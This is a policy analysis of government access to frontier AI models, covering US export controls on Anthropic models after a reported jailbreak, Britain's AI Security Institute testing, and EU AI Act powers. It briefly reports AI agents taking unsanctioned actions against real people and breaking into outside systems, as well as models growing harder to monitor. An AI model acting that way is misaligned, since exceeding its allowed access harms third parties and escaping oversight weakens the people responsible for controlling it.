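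Anthropic called the order "a misunderstanding". It said that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. A source close to the company denied any retreat, and said that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

Both sides agree that the government wanted the model taken down on Friday and that Anthropic considered the flaw minor. Even by the administration's account, less than a day passed between the first call to Anthropic and the letter. The company could not have trained and tested a new safeguard in that time, let alone in 90 minutes. The charge of recklessness therefore rests on Anthropic's refusal to suspend a product while it disputed the evidence. Anthropic understood the request and disagreed with it, so "misunderstanding" is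 too mild a word.

The available evidence about the flaw favours Anthropic. The company reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and said the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

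Officials may have worried less about these vulnerabilities than about the other abilities the safeguards blocked. Fox Business reported their claim that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Mythos's full hacking ability. That would be far more serious than what Anthropic describes, but the administration has published no evidence for it.

### Restoration in two steps

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan, though two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal.

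On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and to the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. The list had more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable, the version with more safeguards, stayed under export controls. Releasing Mythos first makes sense only because the government knew who would use it.

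Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. He wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "approve" is striking because the administration's executive order, signed four weeks earlier, ruled out mandatory licensing.

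### The repaired safeguard and CAISI's test

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. The 99% figure applies to one technique and is little evidence of how Fable would withstand a different one.

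CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. CAISI has not published its own account, and officials had told it that month to stop releasing its assessments. The public therefore doesn't know how long the researchers tested, how many attacks they tried or how often they succeeded.

Taken at face value, the verdict also makes the case for withdrawing Fable worldwide look weaker, if CAISI thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong too. The original order might still have been justified if Commerce thought even a rare bypass of such a capable model was too dangerous, but Lutnick did not publicly explain how the new classifier had changed his assessment.

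### What Anthropic promised

In its post of 30 June, Anthropic committed itself to the following:

- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign its own technical staff to work with the testers.
- It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the new safeguards it builds in response, and share its threat intelligence reports before publication.
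- It will set up teams to work on government priorities and provide "a significant compute allocation", meaning computing power for government testing and research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security and evaluation standard.

Lutnick confirmed part of this in two letters. On 26 June he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". In the final letter, which Reuters saw, he listed a commitment to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW.

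Anthropic's 2024 agreement already provided much of the early access. In 2025 Anthropic also reported that CAISI and AISI had found vulnerabilities in several versions of its classifiers, which they tested before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The promises to notify officials of misuse, show them threat reports in advance and supply computing power go beyond the published terms of the earlier agreements.

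Coercion may not have produced even these promises. Anthropic says the list combines existing work with new proposals, and that it had been working with officials for ten weeks on the approach behind the executive order. Anthropic also faces no penalty for breaking the promises, and it did not say who decides whether a model is advanced enough to qualify. It did not offer access to the model's internals or to company documents, or permission to fine-tune the model, so the government did not gain a deeper kind of access.

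Unlike the voluntary agreements, the order made Anthropic change a safeguard that the company considered adequate and gave officials control over who could use a finished model. Some of that influence outlasted the controls. On the day Lutnick withdrew them, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, would get Mythos 5.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale measures how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easily someone could discover it and turn it into a real attack. Such a scale could have given both sides a firmer basis for their arguments on 12 June. It would also have suited Anthropic, because a flaw that weaker models can reproduce scores low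 on the first measure.

### What the shutdown cost

Fable's users lost the model three days after its release and waited nearly three weeks to get it back. The repaired version rejected harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The organisations using Mythos to repair their software lost it for at least two weeks. European officials and other allies were frustrated to find that their access depended on decisions in Washington.

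Anthropic gave no figure for lost sales in its June statements. Herrera and Nolan called the controls an "existential threat" to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares and had recently been valued at $965 billion. Anthropic could not have known on 12 June how long the ban would last, and a longer one would have done more damage.

### OpenAI's limited release

On the day the government partly restored Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had asked OpenAI to limit the release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American developer to restrict a model ahead of launch.

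| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Binding letter from Commerce | Request from two White House offices |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Stated penalty for ignoring it | Criminal and civil penalties | None |
| Who had access in the meantime | No customers for two weeks, then more than 100 institutions (Mythos only) | About 20 partners |
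| General release | 1 July (Fable), 19 days after the order | 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch |

OpenAI's public statement suggested that it had only told the government who the partners were, but Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. When the limits ended, a White House official denied giving any approval, saying none was necessary (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). The law did not require approval, but Altman's memo is better evidence of what happened in practice. OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said it should not become the "long-term default", according to Fortune (2026).

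The administration didn't single out Anthropic for restriction, but it used harsher means against Anthropic than against OpenAI. Timing explains part of the difference, because OpenAI had not yet released its model and a request was enough. An official also told Axios in June that only models at the level of Mythos or above were a national security threat, which would explain why the government left GPT-5.5 alone even though that model could find the same vulnerabilities. But officials have not published the test results behind that distinction. Pete Hegseth, who had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. His reaction makes it harder to believe that the earlier dispute played no part.

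OpenAI also made its decision two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. In July a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

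## Britain's AI Security Institute and the American request to test first

No British law obliges an AI developer to hand over a model for testing, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) has relied on developers' consent since the government set it up in 2023. Almost all the developers Britain wants to test are American. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes Britain as home to no major developer. Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns it. In September 2026 the White House asked two of the developers to withhold their new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them.

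### Promises at Bletchley Park

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. That November he hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. A group of governments and leading developers, which also included Meta and Microsoft, backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release.

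The plan had no start date and no penalty for a company that did nothing. In April 2024 Politico reported that, of four leading developers, only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to pre-release access. The companies had practical reasons to hesitate, since developers often change a model until shortly before release, and a company that gave Britain an early copy could expect other governments to ask for the same.

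Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on joint testing that same month. It eased the second worry, because one round of tests could serve both governments. By the end of 2024 the two institutes had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In October 2025 an MP asked the government to assess the effect of making pre-release tests mandatory. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that AISI worked in "voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested over 30 models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That figure included models tested only after release.

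### Agreements with prospective suppliers

The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. Like the American memoranda of 2024, they have no legal force, but they cover much more than testing.

Anthropic's memorandum is largely about using AI in public services and the wider economy. It also includes a shorter commitment to work with AISI on capabilities and security risks. OpenAI's memorandum covers public services and possible investment in British data centres, and in it the company promises to share more technical information with AISI. The Google DeepMind agreement offers British scientists priority access to some of the company's research tools and includes plans for an automated laboratory. The company signed a separate research memorandum with AISI.

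The parts on testing are vaguer than an evaluator would want. They don't specify how many days before a release AISI should receive a model, or whether the copy should have reduced safeguards. They also don't address possible objections from another government.

AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for attracting AI investment. A developer that hopes to sell to the government has a reason to treat AISI well, but ministers who want that developer to build a data centre have a reason not to complain if it submits a model late. The memoranda let them keep the delay private. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models are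 being tested (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

The government also depends on these models for its own security. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan said in October 2026 that two government pilots had used frontier AI to help find and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities in public systems. If relations with a developer broke down, Britain could lose the ability to use that developer's models to protect its systems, as well as the ability to test them.

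### What the companies get in return

AISI has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, going by AP's comparison with CAISI. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. A developer could afford its own testers but would struggle to match AISI's links with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of British intelligence that advises on defending against hackers.

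Testing also lets developers fix problems before customers or criminals find them. Narayan described AISI's work as testing systems with developers and fixing vulnerabilities before wide use, in the UK government's announcement of AISI's first report on frontier AI trends, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. OpenAI says it received a good deal of private criticism when AISI tested its biological safeguards.

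In return, the company has to trust AISI with a model that may have no safeguards. AISI damaged that trust in the summer of 2026, when agents in its cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people, and it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. AISI was then ready to resume most of its evaluations.

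### Two simulated networks

AISI tests hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. One range, The Last Ones, requires a chain of 32 steps. No publicly released model had completed it before April 2026, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

That month AISI evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose skill at finding software flaws had alarmed officials in Washington. According to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said the evaluation showed that Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. She also said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work. Early access gave Britain something to offer other governments, though it had no comparable model of its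 own.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the range's defences. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the attacker to find.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate domains, or groups of computers under common administration, for corporate work, management and research. Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that monitored each machine for attacks, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The model began on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no passwords. To succeed, it had to recover the password hash of the research domain's main administrator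 account. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows networks an attacker can often use it in place of the password. AISI told the model the goal but gave no hints.

AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled, as it explains in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The table combines figures from Help Net Security with the run counts in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

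| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (a technical fault stopped a twelfth) | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took GPT-6.2 Astra five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on earlier ranges.

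A mistake in the range's router made the task easier than AISI intended. It let the models send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The test therefore gives much more evidence about how the models spread through a network than about how they get in. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and no security team was watching for intruders.

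The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is partly fair, because better software tools or a human partner could improve a model's performance. But a real company with alert defenders and a correctly configured router might well be harder to attack, so the models could do worse there than in the test.

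At the median price, all twelve GPT-6.2 runs would have cost about $2,000. The five months of expert work on the range accounted for most of the expense, and OpenAI benefited from that work. The results also support OpenAI's own judgment that both models had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety policy.

AISI published the results on its own site on 1 December, including the prices and the router mistake. The public learned far more from this than from CAISI, whose assessments had stayed private since June. But AISI chooses which of its evaluations to publish, and because the government won't list the models it tests, outsiders can't tell how many results AISI holds back. AISI plans to run the same test on other companies' models. Until it does, only OpenAI's models have a public record of hacking skill on this range.

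### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations. AISI was left out of the pre-release evaluations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this had not happened before with an Anthropic model.

The Financial Times first reported the story, and Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised it at Prime Minister's Questions (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). In a letter to a parliamentary committee, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to any organisation outside the United States. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and that the institute's "trusted relationships" still gave it early access to some of the most capable models.

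On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before its partners got the models. "Because they're American companies," the official said, "and this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out." *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day.

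Anthropic probably withheld Mythos 5.1 because of this request. Politico's report appeared more than three weeks after the model's release and did not establish when the White House had first asked. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. British officials had earlier told the Financial Times that they saw a protectionist shift among American technology companies, which would make the decision Anthropic's own. But when it announced the model, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the American government to expand access to partners at home and abroad. It had been doing the same with Mythos 5 since June. After the export controls that month, the company had good reason to wait for approval before giving a more capable model to a foreign government.

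The existing policy the official cited is hard to reconcile with earlier testing. When the two countries tested o1 in 2024, neither country's testers had to wait for the other's. The testing of GPT-6 Astra may fit the policy if American testers finished before AISI began, but nobody has said publicly that they did.

The security argument is stronger. A model that can break into networks is dangerous until defenders have repaired the flaws it can find, and each additional holder adds a chance of misuse or theft. AISI's own accident that summer was a reason for caution, although the official quoted by Politico didn't mention it. Withholding the model from AISI would have done little to prevent theft from the companies themselves. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that the developers' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models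 (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

British officials avoided a public quarrel. A government spokesperson said that AISI continued to work closely with the American government and leading companies, and that no country could tackle these risks alone (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). The timing was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety. For at least a few weeks, the loss may have hurt AISI's testing less than its reputation, because its riskiest cyber tests would still have been on hold if Anthropic had delivered Mythos 5.1 on 1 September.

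### Access after the October reversal

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request after lobbying by Narayan. American developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the White House, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Neither the administration nor the companies immediately commented.

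The next day Narayan confirmed in a speech that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", Google's new flagship. He credited talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. He spoke carefully of work to "retain" access, and ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost it more widely. The government has not published any terms, so it is unclear whether AISI now tests alongside the Americans or must still wait for them to finish.

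When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

By early December, public evidence that access had resumed was good for Google and OpenAI but lacking for Anthropic. Gemini 4 Argon shows that Google was cooperating, but the September reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google may never have stopped. The Zero Energy results prove that AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled. OpenAI had released that model by 19 November, and AISI's summary does not state whether AISI received it before then. The Telegraph listed Anthropic among the companies whose models AISI could test again, but there was no public confirmation that AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or tested any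 later Anthropic model before release.

### When the home government objects

The White House could interrupt AISI's work without a law. No report of the September request mentions a penalty, and Butcher calls it an order, which goes further than Politico's original story. The companies had seen in June what the Commerce Department could do, and they also needed Washington's business and its approval of their foreign partners. AISI could offer them expert tests and useful feedback, which are worth much less to a company than permission to sell its product.

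Voluntary access can therefore fail if either the developer refuses or its home government blocks it. Britain had spent three years improving its relations with developers, but those relations couldn't protect it from another government's decision. Any other country that tests American models by agreement has the same problem.

Even a short delay can defeat the purpose of early testing. If AISI had to wait for the 30-day American review to end, the trusted partners would already be using the model when British testers first saw it. AISI could still warn the NCSC about what the model can do, but its advice on safeguards would come too late for the first users.

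Open models give AISI a partial substitute for American models, since Washington cannot easily withhold them. AISI found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI could therefore learn roughly what American models could do a few months earlier, but not how well their safeguards worked. Even a few months' delay matters because models are changing quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, only about two months before GPT-6 Astra.

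### Whether Britain should legislate

The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models, but in October 2026 AISI's access still rested on voluntary agreements. When MPs asked in May how the government ensured responsible development, Narayan listed AISI, a growing industry of private auditors and regulation "at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. Regulation at the point of use applies to the hospital or bank that uses a model, not the company that trains it. The amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that he announced in October cover how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches, but don't give AISI a right of access to any model.

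A statute could require any company that supplies a frontier model in Britain to give AISI a copy several weeks before British customers get it. It could specify that the copy have reduced safeguards and set a fine for refusal. Every developer would then face the same delay, whereas now a company that cooperates may lose time to a rival that doesn't. Parliament could also make AISI report which companies had complied, ending the government's silence about who gives access. A company facing an informal request from Washington could reply that British law left it no choice.

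Opponents of compulsion worry that AISI would lose developers' goodwill. Developers now give AISI models with the safeguards switched off, and their engineers can help when a test goes wrong. A company that saw AISI as an enforcer might send only what the law required, on the last permitted day, and pass every question to its lawyers. This is a serious drawback, but ministers could reduce it by using the legal power only against companies that refuse. Companies can also cooperate with enforcers, as banks and airlines do daily with inspectors who could punish them.

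The limited reach of British law is a harder problem. Anthropic supplied Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, so a British law that applied when a company released a model in Britain would not have covered it. Parliament could write a broader law that covered any developer doing business in the country, wherever it released the model. But if Washington replaced its request with a formal export control, an American company would have to either break British law and risk a fine or break American law and risk criminal penalties at home. Most American companies would choose the fine or stop selling their best models in Britain.

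Britain would have more influence over a company with many staff and offices in the country. Google DeepMind is the most exposed, and a power that covered its London premises might give Britain access to documents and employees not mentioned in any voluntary agreement. But that power would also give the company a reason to move sensitive work to California, which ministers seeking AI investment would want to avoid. Britain could increase its leverage by acting with other countries. Kendall said in April that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. A developer would find it much harder to abandon all those markets than just one.

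The case for a statute is therefore strongest when a developer is merely reluctant, and weak when the developer's own government forbids it to cooperate. The interruption in September appears to have been mostly of the second kind, and diplomacy ended it within about three weeks of Politico's report. A published agreement that lets American and British testers work on new models at the same time, as they did in 2024, would address that problem more directly than a British fine. Burnham is in a delicate position to ask for one, because he has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, while Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Narayan has left some room for British law to diverge from American policy. Asked in October whether domestic safeguards were futile without the United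 States, he said that Britain would work with its allies but would "go further" where public safety required it (LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*).

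## Access required by law in the European Union and China

In the spring of 2026 Britain had better access to American AI models than the European Union did, although only the EU had an AI law. Britain's AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos in April. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. In May OpenAI offered the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by then the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting a promise of access.

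On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power under the AI Act to demand information and access from developers and to fine those that refuse. Since August 2023, China has required companies to submit public chatbots to officials before launch.

### What the Commission can demand

The relevant part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. Developers have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that these duties still apply if the model is released under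 an open licence.

*Article 91* lets the European Commission demand the documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines in each request.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, run its own evaluation after consulting a board of national representatives. It can do so if a developer's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing.

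The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules for access. The Commission may ask for an ordinary programming interface, the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It can have every level of access that the developer's own employees have. This is full white-box access, and no published American or British agreement goes as far. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any test logging, so that the developer does not learn the test questions.

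Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 sets fines for developers that break the rules, withhold information, refuse access or ignore a required measure. All of this is adversarial access, as defined earlier.

None of these articles lets officials search a developer's offices. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview staff during investigations. But Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* links interviews and visits to a separate power over finished AI systems that a company builds on its own model. ChatGPT seems to be such a system, so officials might still visit OpenAI about that product.

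### One case from request to fine

Suppose a developer has worldwide sales of €20 billion in 2026, and in January 2027 researchers report that its model, which is on sale in Europe, can break into hospital networks. The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue", questioning the company about its tests and safeguards without yet making a formal demand.

The Commission can request a developer's test results under Article 91. If the company deliberately or negligently returns a summary that leaves out the tests its model failed, it could be fined for supplying incomplete information.

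In April the AI Office consults the board and opens an evaluation. The Commission orders the company to provide the model with its filters off by 1 May. Experts the Commission appoints confirm that the model can break into the networks. In June the Commission tells the company to add a safeguard and to withdraw the model from European customers until it does. The company could settle by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding, but it refuses and keeps selling the model.

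In September the Commission opens proceedings and sends its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and it can ask to see the Commission's file. In December the Commission imposes a fine. The ceiling depends on T, the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year:

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 0.03 × T

The maximum fine for this company is €600 million, which is 3% of its €20 billion turnover. The Commission can set a lower fine, and must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, because 3% would be only €3 million and the higher limit applies. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

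The company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission must impose a fine within five years of the end of the offence. Each step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

For any developer above the €500 million threshold, the maximum fine equals about 11 days of sales. A company racing its competitors might accept that fine to keep a model on the market, but losing European customers for six months could easily cost more. The Commission can also act much faster than in this example. If it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the law, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

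### Protecting secrets from competitors

Officials and appointed experts must by law keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential. Officials may request only information they strictly need. When the Commission chooses an expert, it must consider whether the expert shares owners or staff with a developer, and any contract between the two in at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to the choice.

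A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. That gives the Commission more testers to choose from, but it also creates a risk that information will leak between competitors.

Access to the case file could also reveal one company's technology to another. A competitor or business customer may have given the Commission documents about its own technology, and the accused company may need to see them to defend itself. Under the implementing regulation, a few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the company names in advance, can read the unredacted file but may not tell the company what is in it, much like a clean team in a merger. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor during the investigation or the following three years, they must inform the Commission. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

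If a company does not mark its secrets and justify them when asked, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose a secret if it finds an overriding interest in doing so, but it must give the owner at least a week's notice.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to have both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test these models. After release, they must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.

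The first promise has two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. This spares it from repeating months of work for a small update, but the developer makes the comparison itself. It can also skip outside evaluation if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it estimates the risk. A company that offered evaluators poor terms could end up using this exception, since they might turn it down.

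Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act requires developers to evaluate these models and to attack them in search of weaknesses, but its preamble accepts either internal or outside testing. The Code contains a firmer commitment to outside testing, so a company that has not signed it could argue that its own tests are enough.

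*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the promise on evaluators. Meta did not sign any of the Code but is still subject to the Act and to the Commission's powers.

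### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in Europe, says supervision had been "very cooperative" until then. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Euractiv had reported them earlier that week in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

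The European Commission sent one set of requests to developers of the most advanced models, asking about security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission has not disclosed how many developers received the safety questions, but press reports often combine the two sets, which can give the impression that it questioned 30 developers about dangerous capabilities. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reports that the Commission would not name the recipients or their countries. Arab 48 reports that they included Chinese companies.

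The August requests appear to be binding, although their title, "Simple request for information", has caused some confusion about whether companies had to reply. According to Mondaq, a company may decline a "simple" request about a finished AI system. But Article 91, which covers models, has no such exemption. It requires the developer to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply.

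By mid-October the press had named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of formal requests from the AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily after their AI agents broke into outside systems that summer. The AI Office sent the requests because it found those documents insufficient.

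On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

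In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. There is no public record of the Commission using Article 92 to test a model, ordering a measure under Article 93 or fining anyone under Article 101.

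The EU's best-known access to a model came through negotiation. On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Anthropic proposed access in late May, that the two sides then argued for months over its type and scope, and that American export controls caused further delay. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA advises on cybersecurity and does not enforce the AI Act, so its tests do not replace an evaluation by the AI Office.

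### Whether the AI Office can use its powers

Days before the powers took effect, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission announced 38 more posts for the Office that week. By October the whole Office employed about 125 people, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (The New Indian Express). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said this was nowhere near enough.

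That is probably enough people to send requests and study the answers. It is also enough for an occasional evaluation if the Office hires outside experts and draws on its 60-member scientific panel, but not enough to test every important release. AISI, which has years of experience, needed five months and a contractor to build a single cyber range. The Commission was still developing its own secure test environments in September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those are ready, it may have to run tests on the developers' own computers, as voluntary evaluators usually do.

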